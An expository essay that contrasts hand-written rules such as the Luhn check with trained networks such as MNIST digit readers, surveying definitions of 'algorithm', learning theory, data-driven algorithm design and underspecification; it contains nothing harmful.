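# Machine Learning as Algorithm Design, and Where Learned Systems Go Beyond Written Rules

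## Two ways to make a computer do something

People make software in two ways. A programmer can work out the rules for a task and write them in a programming language, which produces a rule-based system such as a payroll system or tax calculator. Or people can collect examples of the task done correctly, pick a formula with many adjustable numbers, and run a procedure that adjusts the numbers until the formula's outputs match the examples. This second method is machine learning, and people use it to build speech recognition systems and chatbots. The adjusting procedure is called the learner, and the formula it produces is called a trained model. Two small tasks, checking a card number and reading a handwritten digit, show why both methods are needed.

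### Checking a card number

The last digit of a payment card number carries no information about the bank or the customer. Issuers add it, as Scientific American explains, so that the whole number passes an arithmetic test called the Luhn check. Hans Peter Luhn of IBM filed for a patent on a hand-held device for the job in January 1954. The problem he had in mind was clerical. People who copy long part numbers from an order to an invoice often swap two digits, and, as Luhn (1960), in *Computer for Verifying Numbers*, points out, simply adding up the digits cannot reveal a swap, because the sum is the same in any order. Doubling every other digit makes position count. The rule has three steps:

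1. Go through the number from right to left. Leave the last digit alone, double the next, leave the next, double the next, and so on.
2. Where doubling gives a two-digit number, add its two digits together, so that 16 becomes 7.
3. Add everything up. The number is valid if the total is a multiple of 10.

For the number 79927398713 this gives:

| Digit | 7 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 |
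|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled? | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no |
| Counts as | 7 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 3 |

The total is 70, so the number is valid. Swapping the last two digits makes them count as 6 and 1 instead of 2 and 3, so the total becomes 72 and the number fails. The check misses one swap of neighbouring digits, that of 0 and 9, because 9 doubled is 18, and 1 + 8 is 9 again.

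The Luhn rule is part of ISO 7812-1, the international card-numbering standard, according to the University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm*. The rule therefore serves as a specification, a statement of what a system should do that anyone can use to judge whether its behaviour is right. Every number has a correct answer, and a programmer whose code gives a different one can find the faulty line.

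### Reading a handwritten digit

*The MNIST Database* (LeCun, Cortes and Burges) contains 60,000 images of handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, each labeled from 0 to 9. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel is a number from 0 for blank paper to 255 for full ink. A program that reads digits has to turn these 784 numbers into one of ten answers.

A rule for recognizing a 7 is hard to write. "A horizontal bar with a stroke running down from its right end" excludes crossed sevens and includes some people's ones. "Bar" and "stroke" would also each need a rule in terms of pixels. Reading digits is a fuzzy task, meaning one that people can do but for which no one can state complete rules.

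In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, to write out a small digit-reading network number by number, without access to the images. Its networks got 49.6% of the test images right on average. Comparing each image with the average picture of each digit gets 82.0%, and training a network of the same size gets 96.7%. This is evidence that a rule for reading digits is hard to state, but a test of one language model can't show that nobody could ever state it. Still, the methods that LeCun and colleagues list all use the training images. Their error rates range from 12.0% for a single weighted sum of the pixels per digit to 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks in 2012.

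### How a small network computes and learns

The network that Goworek and colleagues trained takes in the 784 pixel values, passes them through two layers of 32 units each, and ends in ten outputs, one per digit. The largest output gives the answer. Each unit in the two layers does the same small calculation. It multiplies every incoming number by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes on the result if it is positive and zero otherwise:

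*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*,  output = max(0, *z*)

Without the cut at zero, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum, the method with the 12% error rate.

This network has 26,506 weights if biases are included, as they usually are. Its architecture, the arrangement of units and connections, stays the same throughout training, so the weights determine what it computes. The network can read digits with one setting of the weights, but nearly all other settings produce nonsense.

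Training starts from random weights and needs a number for how wrong the outputs are. That number is the loss. A simple choice is the squared error, (target − output)², averaged over the examples. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. For each weight, calculus gives the slope of the loss, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose a little, and the learner moves the weight a short way in the opposite direction:

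new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope

Suppose a single unit has inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.4 and −0.2, and bias 0.1. Its output is 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the correct output is 1, the loss is 0.6² = 0.36. The slope for each weight is −2 × 0.6 × its input, which is −1.2 for the first weight and −0.6 for the second. The bias behaves like a weight whose input is always 1, so its slope is also −1.2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.52 and −0.14, and the bias becomes 0.22. The output rises to 0.67 and the loss falls to about 0.11.

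In a full network, a technique called backpropagation calculates the slopes for the earlier layers from those for the later ones. Training takes thousands of steps, each usually based on a batch of images, and no one decides what a particular unit should respond to.

A low loss on the training images is little evidence by itself that a network can classify new ones. A program that merely stored all 60,000 images with their labels would make no mistakes on them but could not classify any others. The goal is generalisation, correct behaviour on inputs that were not in the training data, and people measure it by holding some data back. LeCun and colleagues also ensured that nobody who wrote digits for the training set wrote any for the test set, so recognising a particular person's handwriting does not help a network on the test.

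Researchers choosing between settings normally hold back a third set of data, the validation set. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, trained small networks on images of Japanese characters, using 54,000 images to fit the weights, 6,000 to choose which version to keep, and 10,000 only for the final score. Choosing by test score would let the test set influence the model, and the score would then overstate how well the model does on new images.

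The score also depends on where the test images come from. NIST, the US standards institute that collected the MNIST digits, had intended to use census employees' writing for training and high-school students' writing for testing. The employees' writing was much cleaner, so LeCun and colleagues mixed both groups into both sets. A good MNIST score therefore shows that a system works on new writing from the same mixture, but the system might not do as well on a third group of writers.

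Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, come from the same procedure at a much larger scale. In the first stage, pretraining, the network processes an enormous collection of documents cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1 and 0.7 if it was 0.5. Gradient descent on this loss yields a model that continues text plausibly. Developers then train the model to imitate good answers, collect ratings of its own answers from people or other models, and use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more probable. For programming and mathematics, an automatic check of the result can supply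 the reward. People choose the text, the ratings and the checks without writing down the rules of English grammar.

### Where the contrast came from

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, proposed teaching a machine after estimating how long it would take to program one by hand. He thought that a computer able to pass for a person in written conversation would need at most about a billion binary digits of storage. At his own rate of about a thousand digits of program a day, sixty people might write that much in fifty years, if they discarded nothing. "Some more expeditious method seems desirable," he wrote. He suggested starting with a simple "child-programme" that a teacher would educate, partly with reward signals, which make the preceding behaviour more likely to recur, and punishment signals, which make it less likely.

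Turing also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will behave. He answered that those rules never change, and that learning alters more modest rules with "only an ephemeral validity". In present-day terms, the learning algorithm stays fixed while the weights change. He expected the teacher to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", whereas someone using a machine for ordinary computation wants a clear picture of its state at every moment.

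Arthur Samuel of IBM had a working example by the end of the decade. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (Samuel, 1959) describes a program that looked several moves ahead and scored the resulting positions with a weighted sum of features, such as mobility and control of the centre. Samuel supplied the rules of the game, the look-ahead and a list of 38 candidate features. The program used 16 of these features at a time and set their signs and weights itself. It compared its score for a position with the score it got by looking further ahead, and when the two differed, it shifted weight from some features to others. According to Samuel, 8 or 10 hours of play were enough for a program to become better at the game than the person who wrote it.

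He admitted that he had tried and failed to define some concepts that expert players seemed to use, and that he had found no satisfactory way for the program to invent its own features. In a modern network, training the inner layers produces such features.

In his 1959 paper, Samuel wrote that programming computers to learn from experience should eventually "eliminate the need for much of this detailed programming effort". People still program the learner, but are spared much of the detail. This wording is more careful than the definition often credited to him, that machine learning is the field that gives computers "the ability to learn without being explicitly programmed", which does not appear in the paper. In a 1962 essay, quoted in *Arthur Samuel and the 'Frontier of Automation'* (2021), he similarly called for an automatic test of the current weights and "a mechanism for altering the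 weight assignment so as to maximise the performance", and wrote that a machine "so programmed" would learn.

In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant treats learning as "knowledge acquisition in the absence of explicit programming". By this definition, a machine has learned a program for a task if it acquired the program by any means other than explicit programming, so learning and programming both give the machine a program but differ in how it gets one. Valiant had in mind skills such as recognising a table, which people have without being able to state the algorithm they use.

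The definition had to exclude programming disguised as learning. A teacher with full control over the examples and their order could use them as a code to spell out a program instruction by instruction. Valiant therefore had the examples arrive at random, as they occur in nature, and let the learner ask about further cases. He proved that under these conditions some classes of rules can be learned in a feasible number of steps. He regarded pure programming and pure learning as extremes, with many familiar ways of learning in between.

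Modern training seems to belong in between as well. Engineers do not write a network's weights, but they do write the learner, and they choose the data, architecture and loss with a particular behaviour in mind. Whether that counts as designing an algorithm depends partly on how broadly the word "algorithm" is used. Training can produce networks that read digits that no one can describe in rules, yet *Spec2Weights* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) found that it did no better than guessing on the Luhn check, a three-step rule. Someone who doubts a Luhn program can read it against the rule and fix the faulty line, but someone who doubts a trained digit reader has only 26,506 numbers and a test score to go on, and it is less clear what they can check or change.

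## What counts as an algorithm

In machine learning, "the algorithm" can mean the learner, the trained model, or a method the trained model uses internally. For the digit reader, the learner is gradient descent with its learning rate, batches of images and stopping rule. The trained model is the network with its 26,506 weights. The internal method, if the network has one, would be something one person could explain to another, such as finding strokes and then checking how they join.

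Enni and Assent (2021), in *Learning by Design*, make the same distinction between learner and model. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, also counts at least two algorithms in such a system, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. Knowing a model's architecture is not enough to know its internal method. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) explains that all networks with the same architecture share a template, but the weights determine which algorithm a trained network carries out.

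The learning procedure is a set of written rules, and anyone can check its code against the formula for gradient descent. The trained model counts as an algorithm under some definitions but not others. A definition alone can't establish whether the model follows an internal method, because that depends on the particular network.

### Knuth's five conditions

The best-known definition comes from the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whose five conditions appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* (2013). The trained digit reader meets all of them:

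| Condition | What it requires | In the digit reader |
|---|---|---|
| Finiteness | The procedure stops after a finite number of steps | 26,432 multiplications, then it stops |
| Definiteness | Every step is precise and unambiguous | The architecture and weights fix every sum |
| Input | The procedure may start from given quantities | 784 pixel values |
| Output | The procedure gives results | Ten numbers, of which the largest marks the digit |
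| Effectiveness | A person could do each step exactly with pencil and paper | Multiplying, adding and comparing |

At ten seconds per multiplication, a patient person could classify one image by hand in about 73 hours.

A chatbot can count as an algorithm even though it usually picks each token at random, which is not a definite step. The logician Yuri Gurevich (2025), in *Basic interactive algorithms*, treats such a procedure as a deterministic algorithm that gets its choices from outside, perhaps from someone flipping a coin. On this view, the network computes each token's probability by a fixed rule, and the random choice based on those probabilities is not part of the algorithm. The same treatment works for a learner that starts from random weights.

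A giant lookup table meets Knuth's conditions as easily as the network does. A table could mark each of the 100 billion 11-digit numbers as valid or invalid under the Luhn check. At one bit per number, it would fill 12.5 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Looking up a number is finite, definite and effective, and the answer always matches the three-step rule. Knuth's conditions exclude vague instructions such as "season to taste", but they don't distinguish a method for working out answers from a list of those answers.

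### Descriptions above the level of the program

Many theorists therefore expect more of an algorithm than the right outputs. Gurevich (2011), in *What is an algorithm?*, gives the example of checking whether a word reads the same backwards. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. With one tape, it needs a number of steps that grows almost with the square of the word's length. With two tapes, the number grows only in proportion to the length. The two machines give the same answers by different algorithms.

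Gurevich defines the classical, step-by-step kind of algorithm by three postulates. Such an algorithm moves through a sequence of states, each state is a mathematical structure (a set of objects with operations and relations on them), and each step examines only a bounded part of the state. The objects can be anything from bits to circles in a plane, so the definition covers algorithms at any level of abstraction. He doubts that any definition can cover all kinds of algorithms, because people keep inventing new ones, as they have with numbers. A trained network satisfies his postulates, since it performs a fixed number of simple operations.

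For the logician Yiannis Moschovakis (2014), in *What is an algorithm?*, a lecture with the same title, an algorithm is a recursive definition, one that reduces a problem to another case of itself. Machines only implement it. Euclid's method for the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides both *x* and *y*, takes one line:

gcd(*x*, *y*) = *y* if the remainder of *x* ÷ *y* is 0, and otherwise gcd(*y*, remainder of *x* ÷ *y*)

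Gurevich objects that the mathematical meaning of such an equation does not specify how to carry out the calculation. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi, quoted in *A recursion theoretic foundation of computation over real numbers* (2020), holds that an algorithm is both an abstract machine and a recursive definition, and that neither view describes it fully.

Both sides of this dispute still distinguish an algorithm from the code for a particular computer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a scheme by the logician Giuseppe Primiero that has six layers, from top to bottom: intention, specification, algorithm, source code, machine code and running program. A Luhn checker has all six. The developers of a digit reader have an intention, a set of examples in place of a full specification, and a running program, but they have nothing at the algorithm layer unless someone can supply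 it afterwards.

### Succinct algorithms

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, tries to make the relation between algorithm and program exact. He represents both as graphs, in which points joined by arrows stand for places in the procedure, such as the start, the inside of a loop and the end. Each arrow is labelled with the operation that leads to the next place. In a program, the labels are primitive instructions of a particular machine, such as "move one cell to the left". In an algorithm, they are operations on an abstract data structure, a set of values with permitted operations, such as the whole numbers with subtraction and a test for zero. The data structure does not specify how a machine stores the numbers. To implement the algorithm, a programmer replaces each arrow with a small program for its operation and joins these programs at the points.

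Seiller's main example is Euclid's method in two versions. One takes remainders. Starting from 48 and 18, it gets 12, then 6, then 0, so the greatest common divisor is 6. The other only subtracts, going through 48 − 18 = 30, 30 − 18 = 12, 18 − 12 = 6, 12 − 6 = 6 and 6 − 6 = 0. Every program that implements the subtraction version also implements the remainder version, because repeated subtraction is one way to find a remainder. The reverse is not true, because a program could find the remainder by long division. One program can implement several algorithms, some more detailed than others, so two researchers who describe the same network at different levels of detail could both be right.

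By this definition, a trained network is itself an algorithm. Its layers are a list of matrices, which are tables of weights, and "multiply by this matrix" can be the label on an arrow. Seiller thinks that this misses what algorithms are for, since people expect them to be "intelligible and communicable descriptions". He keeps the definition but adds a test of length. Choose a function *f* that grows more slowly than *n*, so that *f*(*n*)/*n* approaches zero as *n* grows. A program *P* admits an *f*-succinct algorithm if it implements some algorithm *A* with

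size(*A*) ≤ *f*(size(*P*))

The square root of *n* is a possible choice, but half of *n* is not, because its ratio to *n* stays at one half. Seiller leaves the choice open. The square root sets a strict limit. If the digit reader stores each weight in 32 bits, it takes up 848,192 bits, and its algorithm would have to fit into about 920 bits, or 115 characters of plain text.

The test must also restrict what counts as a description. Otherwise a graph with a single arrow labelled "read the digit" would be a very short algorithm for every program that reads digits. One way to rule this out is to require that a fixed procedure can rebuild the program from the description. Seiller assumes such a procedure when he relates succinct algorithms to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description from which a fixed machine can reproduce an object. He relies on this assumption in Proposition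 2, which states that the share of programs of size *n* that admit an *f*-succinct algorithm tends to zero as *n* grows.

The proof is by counting. Suppose that every string of bits is a program and that *f* is the square root. There are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 programs of 16 bits. A succinct description of one can have at most 4 bits, and there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 such strings, counting the empty one. Each description yields at most one program, so at most 31 of the 65,536 programs, or 0.05%, have a succinct algorithm. For programs of 100 bits, there are only 2,047 succinct descriptions for about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. In general, the share of *n*-bit programs with a succinct algorithm is below 2^(*f*(*n*) + 1 − *n*), which shrinks towards zero because *n* grows faster than *f*(*n*).

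Seiller concludes that nobody should expect networks with generic weights to have succinct algorithms. This is reasonable for weights drawn at random, but the proposition counts all possible programs equally and also applies to written software. Almost all possible programs of a million characters lack a short description, but the ones programmers write almost always have one. Training doesn't pick weights at random either, since it moves them towards a low loss.

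There is some evidence that this movement adds structure. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) estimates how far weights can be compressed. It reports that random starting weights are incompressible, and that their complexity falls during training but rises again when a network begins to overfit, or fit quirks of the training data that don't carry over to new data.

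Compression is weaker evidence than it may seem, though. Although a succinct algorithm implies a short description, a short description of a network need not contain an algorithm that the network follows. Suppose a short program generates a million card numbers and labels them by the Luhn rule, and someone trains a large network on them. That program, the learner's code and the random seed together are a short description of the weights, because anyone could use them to rerun the training and get the same network, but doing so would not show them how the network works.

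Some trained networks have known internal methods. For example, *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) extracts a discrete model from a trained network and verifies that this model matches a target algorithm exactly, although the guarantee extends to the network itself only under further assumptions.

### Origin, form and understanding

People mostly meet two combinations: code that someone wrote and can explain, and weights that came from training and that nobody can explain. It is easy to conclude that written programs are the understandable ones. Less typical cases separate how a program came about, what form it has, and whether anyone understands it:

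| Case | Origin | Form | Can someone explain how it works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table for card numbers | Filled in by a short program | List of answers | Yes, but not why an answer is right |
| Large climate model | Written by people | Explicit code | Often not as a whole |
| Small decision tree | Learned from data | Explicit rules | Yes |
| Network with hand-set weights | Written by a person | Weights | Yes |

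The lookup table gives the same answers as the Luhn rule but does not carry out the rule. Using the table means finding a row and reading the entry, without doubling or adding. To learn why a number is valid, someone would need the rule that produced the table. A table of people's judgements about handwriting might not come from any such rule.

Creel gives climate models as an example of written code that its own makers may not understand. Scientists build these models from sub-models of oceans, ice, clouds and vegetation, and add kludges, which are local fixes that make the program work but have no theoretical basis. A programmer can read any line, but the kludges may change which algorithm the whole program follows. Creel therefore distinguishes two kinds of transparency, knowing which algorithm a program follows and knowing how its code carries out that algorithm. A million-line program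 can lack both even though people wrote all of it.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a result. A bank might use one to check whether an applicant has missed a payment in the past year and then whether their income exceeds a certain amount. A learning algorithm can choose the questions and the income cut-off from data on past loans, and a loan officer could still follow the resulting tree on paper. A tree with 20 questions in a row has the same form, but it can have over a million endings, too many for anyone to take in as a whole.

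Setting weights by hand is practical for simple tasks. A network can find the larger of two positive numbers *a* and *b* by adding the outputs of two units, one that computes max(0, *a* − *b*) and one that computes max(0, *b*). For 7 and 3 this gives 4 + 3 = 7, and for 2 and 5 it gives 0 + 5 = 5. All the weights are 1, −1 or 0, and each has an obvious purpose. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* also begins with a network whose weights implement an explicit algorithm, and warns that ordinary training may move them to values with no clear relation to it. The network would keep its architecture and might do its task better, but the explanation of the original weights would no longer apply.

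## The argument that learning is algorithm design

Some computer scientists regard machine learning as one more way of designing algorithms. Their argument has three premises:

1. People choose the learner, the architecture, the data and the loss.
2. Together, these choices state what the finished system should do.
3. Training searches for a program that meets this statement.

If all three hold, training is algorithm design with the last step, writing the program, automated.

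### Two versions of the argument

The mathematician Bruno Buchberger reaches this conclusion from the study of "automatic programming", which means using algorithms to derive a program from a problem statement. His *Symbolic Computation in Software Science* (2021) begins with a calendar that has to detect clashing appointments. Two appointments clash if some moment lies within both. Once someone has written that sentence in logic, a known algorithm can turn it into a test a computer can run, which checks whether one appointment starts during the other.

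Other problems have no such sentence to start from. Buchberger's example is deciding whether an English sentence reports that two people cooperate. A definition could start with "working together" and "having a common goal", but rivals can share a goal and fight over it, so the definition needs more and more exceptions. Machine learning replaces the definition with many sentences and their correct answers, and training fits an algorithm to them. Buchberger compares this to fitting a line through points, and calls machine learning "a numerical, rather than a symbolic, approach to automatic programming". He says its main deficiency is that usually nobody can explain why the resulting algorithm works.

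Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who also worked on Tesla's Autopilot, popularized a similar argument in his 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. In his account, a programmer writing code picks one point in the space of possible programs, while someone training a network sets a goal, such as matching a set of examples or winning at Go, and chooses an architecture, which determines the part of the space to search. He compared the dataset and architecture to source code, and training to compiling, which automatically translates source code into machine instructions. When a network fails on rare cases, its developers add labelled examples of those cases instead of editing a line of code. Karpathy expected that people would have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

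Karpathy (2025) has since changed the emphasis, writing in *Verifiability* that hand-written software automates what people can specify, while trained networks automate what people can verify. A task suits training if the system can start over, make many attempts and get an automatic reward for each. For other tasks, developers have to rely on imitation or hope that the network generalises. Karpathy (2026), in *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, adds that a model's strengths also depend on which tasks its developers chose to train it on. The change makes the argument stronger in some fields than in others. A proof checker is already a specification, since it determines whether any proof is correct, but nothing comparable exists for a good business strategy.

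Textbooks make the same case more cautiously. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) recommends machine learning when a task is too complex to program or the program must adapt to changing inputs. Tom Mitchell's standard definition, which Enni and Assent quote, is that a program learns if its performance at some tasks, by some measure, improves with experience. Someone has to choose the tasks, the measure and the experience beforehand, so Enni and Assent conclude that models are "not just learned, but also *designed*, albeit indirectly".

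They list eight kinds of choice and illustrate them with an imaginary system that sorts social media pictures by the objects in them. Its developers add mirrored and slightly shifted copies of each picture, because a mirrored picture of a dog still shows a dog. They pick an architecture that compares neighbouring pixels, because they expect shapes and textures to matter. Someone else could dispute the reason for each choice.

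People do make the choices in the first premise, though sometimes indirectly. Nobody reads all the text used to train a large language model, but people choose its sources. By 2017, as Karpathy noted, researchers were already using automatic searches to find architectures, but they still chose the range of architectures to search.

### How many examples the search needs

With Valiant's framework, we can say exactly when a search through candidate rules will succeed. Suppose the learner has a finite set *H* of candidates, one of which is right. It sees *m* random examples and outputs any candidate that fits them all. A candidate counts as bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new cases from the same source.

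A bad candidate fits one random example with a probability of at most 1 − ε, and all *m* examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^*m*. There are at most |*H*| bad candidates, so the probability that any of them survives is at most |*H*|(1 − ε)^*m*. Natarajan (1989), in *On Learning from Exercises*, uses the same elimination argument. Because (1 − ε)^*m* is never more than *e*^(−ε*m*), the risk of ending up with a bad rule is at most δ if

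*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln|*H*| + ln(1/δ))

Suppose a doctor records 20 yes-or-no facts about each patient, and the right rule is a conjunction, a list of conditions joined by "and", such as "fever and cough and no rash". Each fact can be required, forbidden or ignored, which gives about 3²⁰, or 3.5 billion, candidate rules. For an error rate of at most 5% with 99% confidence, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. The formula gives 20 × (21.97 + 4.61), so 532 patients are enough. The search is also easy, because the learner can start with all 40 possible conditions and strike out every one that some positive case violates.

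The same formula is useless for a network. A million 32-bit weights have 2^32,000,000 possible settings. The natural logarithm of that number is about 22.2 million, so the formula requires about 444 million examples. Even the small digit reader, with its 26,506 weights, would require 11.8 million. Fitting all 60,000 MNIST training images would guarantee only an error rate below 980%, which tells us nothing because no error rate can exceed 100%. The trained network misclassifies 3.3% of the test images.

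This does not contradict the theorem, which gives a number of examples that is always enough, whichever fitting candidate the learner picks. Gradient descent is more likely to reach some settings that fit than others. Something about the settings it reaches must explain why real networks generalise, and one proposal is that it tends to find short programs.

For networks, then, the third premise correctly describes what training does, but it does not guarantee that training will succeed. Gradient descent can fail to find a good program even when the architecture can represent one, as its failure on the Luhn check suggests.

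### Where data tune a written algorithm

The argument applies most literally where people write part of an algorithm and use data to determine the rest. In an early example, Natarajan described a "meta-algorithm" that takes the full statement of a problem together with solved examples and outputs an efficient program for it. One application was finding integrals. The standard rules determine which steps are allowed, but trying every sequence of steps takes too long, and the examples show which step tends to help with which expression. The examples only make the search faster, since what counts as a correct answer is already known without them.

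Gupta and Roughgarden (2020), in *Data-Driven Algorithm Design*, turned this kind of tuning into a general theory. One of their examples is the knapsack problem, in which someone has to pack the most valuable set of items into a bag of limited capacity. A quick method is to score each item, go through the items from the highest score to the lowest, and pack each one that still fits. With value *v* and size *s*, the score is

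*v* / *s*^ρ

The number ρ sets how heavily size counts. At ρ = 0 the method ranks items by value alone, and at ρ = 1 by value per unit of size. Neither is always better, as two bags of capacity 10 show:

| Items (value, size) | Packed at ρ = 0 | Packed at ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (9, 8), (6, 5), (6, 5) | The first item, worth 9 | The other two, worth 12 |
| (10, 10), (2, 1) | The first item, worth 10 | The second item, worth 2 |

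The first bag needs a ρ above about 0.86 and the second a ρ below about 0.70, so the best setting depends on which kind of bag is more common. A company can find it by trying many values of ρ on its past orders.

How well the chosen value will do on future orders depends on how many different behaviours the family contains. Balcan (2020) counts these behaviours in *Data-driven Algorithm Design*. As ρ rises, any two items swap places in the ranking at most once. With 100 items there are 4,950 pairs, so the method can behave in at most 4,951 ways on one bag, however finely someone adjusts ρ. Across *m* bags, it can behave in at most 4,950*m* + 1 ways.

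The family could overfit freely on *m* bags only if it could produce all 2^*m* patterns of good and bad results on them. That is impossible for more than 16 bags, because 2¹⁷ is larger than 4,950 × 17 + 1. The largest number of cases on which every pattern is possible is called the pseudo-dimension, and the number of training examples needed grows in proportion to it. For this family, the pseudo-dimension grows only with the logarithm of the number of items. The packed items fit into the bag for any learned value of ρ, because the written part of the algorithm checks the capacity.

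Large organisations already tune algorithms like this. In 2016 and 2017 the US communications regulator bought back broadcasting licences from television stations and resold the frequencies for mobile internet, which raised about $10 billion. Gupta and Roughgarden explain that the regulator's algorithm for choosing which stations stayed on the air favoured valuable stations and penalised those that interfered with many others. The regulator chose the exact formula by trial and error on made-up cases. CPLEX, a commercial optimisation program, has 135 adjustable parameters, and its manual says "you may need to experiment with them". In biology, researchers line up related DNA sequences with a standard algorithm and use known alignments to set its penalties for gaps and mismatches (Blum, 2026, *Approximation Guarantees for Data-Driven Algorithm Design*).

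A related field, algorithms with predictions, uses a trained model's predictions to guide a written algorithm. *Algorithms with Predictions* (Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii, 2020) starts with the example of looking up an entry in a sorted list. Ordinary binary search checks the middle and discards half the list each time, so a million entries take about 20 steps. If a model predicts the entry's position, the algorithm can start there, check at doubling distances until it passes the entry, then binary search the last stretch it jumped over. This takes about 2 log₂ η steps if the prediction is off by η places, or 6 steps for an error of 8 places. With the worst possible prediction, the algorithm still finds the entry, in about 40 steps.

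Bad advice can do more harm when decisions are hard to undo. In a second example, a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $100, without knowing how long she will keep skiing. If she rents for 100 days and then buys, she never pays more than twice what she would have paid had she known. A forecast can improve on this, but if she trusts it completely, a wrong forecast of a short season could leave her renting forever. She can compromise by buying on day 50 if the forecast is for more than 100 days, and on day 200 otherwise. Suppose the forecast is for a long season and she buys on day 50, paying $149 in total. She could have paid $100 if the forecast was right, or $50 if it was wrong and she stopped that day. More generally, she can choose a number λ between 0 and 1 and buy on day 100λ if the forecast is for a long season, or on day 100/λ if it is for a short one. Her cost is then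 at most 1 + λ times the minimum when the forecast is right, and at most 1 + 1/λ times the minimum however wrong it is.

The learned Bloom filter shows which guarantees survive when a neural network replaces part of an algorithm. An ordinary Bloom filter is a compact substitute for a long list, such as a blacklist of dangerous websites. It recognises every site on the list but sometimes flags a harmless one. Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Reimagines the Building Blocks of Computing* traces the learned version to a 2018 paper by Tim Kraska and a team at Google. In this version, a network first classifies each address, and a small ordinary filter then checks every address the network classifies as harmless. The designers know in advance which listed sites the network misses and store those in the small filter, so the combination catches every listed site, however poor the network is. The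 rate of false alarms has no such guarantee. Mitzenmacher and Vassilvitskii point out that engineers estimate it from test queries, and that it may be higher if future queries are different.

These guarantees come from a proof about the written part, and each new design needs its own proof. The survey *Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a language model can supply the predictions, but that there is no guarantee without a new model of the problem and a new proof.

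### Whether examples state what is wanted

In the knapsack problem, a written rule defines a correct packing before any data come in. A program that reads digits has no such rule and must rely on examples to define a correct reading, but a theorem shows that examples alone are not enough.

David Wolpert proved the "no free lunch" theorem in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996). It states that, averaged over all possible rules, no learner is better than another on cases it has not seen. For example, a rule over three yes-or-no facts has eight possible inputs. If a learner has seen the right answers for six, there are four ways to fill in the other two. If all four are equally likely, any learner will get one of the two right on average, even one that always guesses the opposite of what the examples suggest. The same holds for any number of inputs.

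The usual reply is that the rules people care about are not a random draw from all possible rules. The no free lunch theorem weights every rule equally, just as Seiller's counting argument weights every program equally. If every rule were equally likely, changing one pixel of a 7 would make it a different digit nine times out of ten. Real problems have regularities, and a learner biased towards those regularities can do better than chance on most of these problems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) found that networks designed for images could also generalise on tables of data from unrelated fields, which suggests that many real problems share some regularities.

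This reply defeats the theorem as an argument against machine learning, but it also implies that the data are only part of the statement. Enni and Assent call the rest inductive bias, a preference among the models that fit the data. Developers set part of this bias when they choose an architecture and a loss function, often without knowing which preference they are setting. For example, experiments that Enni and Assent cite found that image networks relied heavily on texture to recognise objects, whereas many researchers had assumed that the networks built up larger and larger shapes.

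*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) shows that networks can meet their developers' stated requirements equally well and still perform differently on other inputs. The researchers trained 50 image classifiers with the same data, architecture and loss, and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. Accuracy varied between the networks with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary test and about 2.4 points on pixelated versions of the images.

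Language models can differ far more. In *BERTs of a Feather Do Not Generalize Together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained 100 copies of a language model called BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. But on pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the second sentence does not follow from the first, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%.

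Later work found that the problem varies between data sets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller and colleagues, 2021) compared many models and found that those with better scores on familiar data usually did better on new kinds of data too, though the link was weak for some data sets, including one of tissue images from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues (2023) found real data sets on which models with better scores on familiar data sometimes did worse on new kinds. A good test score therefore often indicates how well a model will do in other conditions, but developers can't assume that it does, which also complicates testing.

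A defender of the argument can answer that written specifications have gaps too. When Buchberger gave the calendar problem to reasonably experienced developers, a few of them wrongly specified that two appointments clash if the first starts or ends during the second. That rule misses the clash when the first runs from 9 to 12 and the second from 10 to 11.

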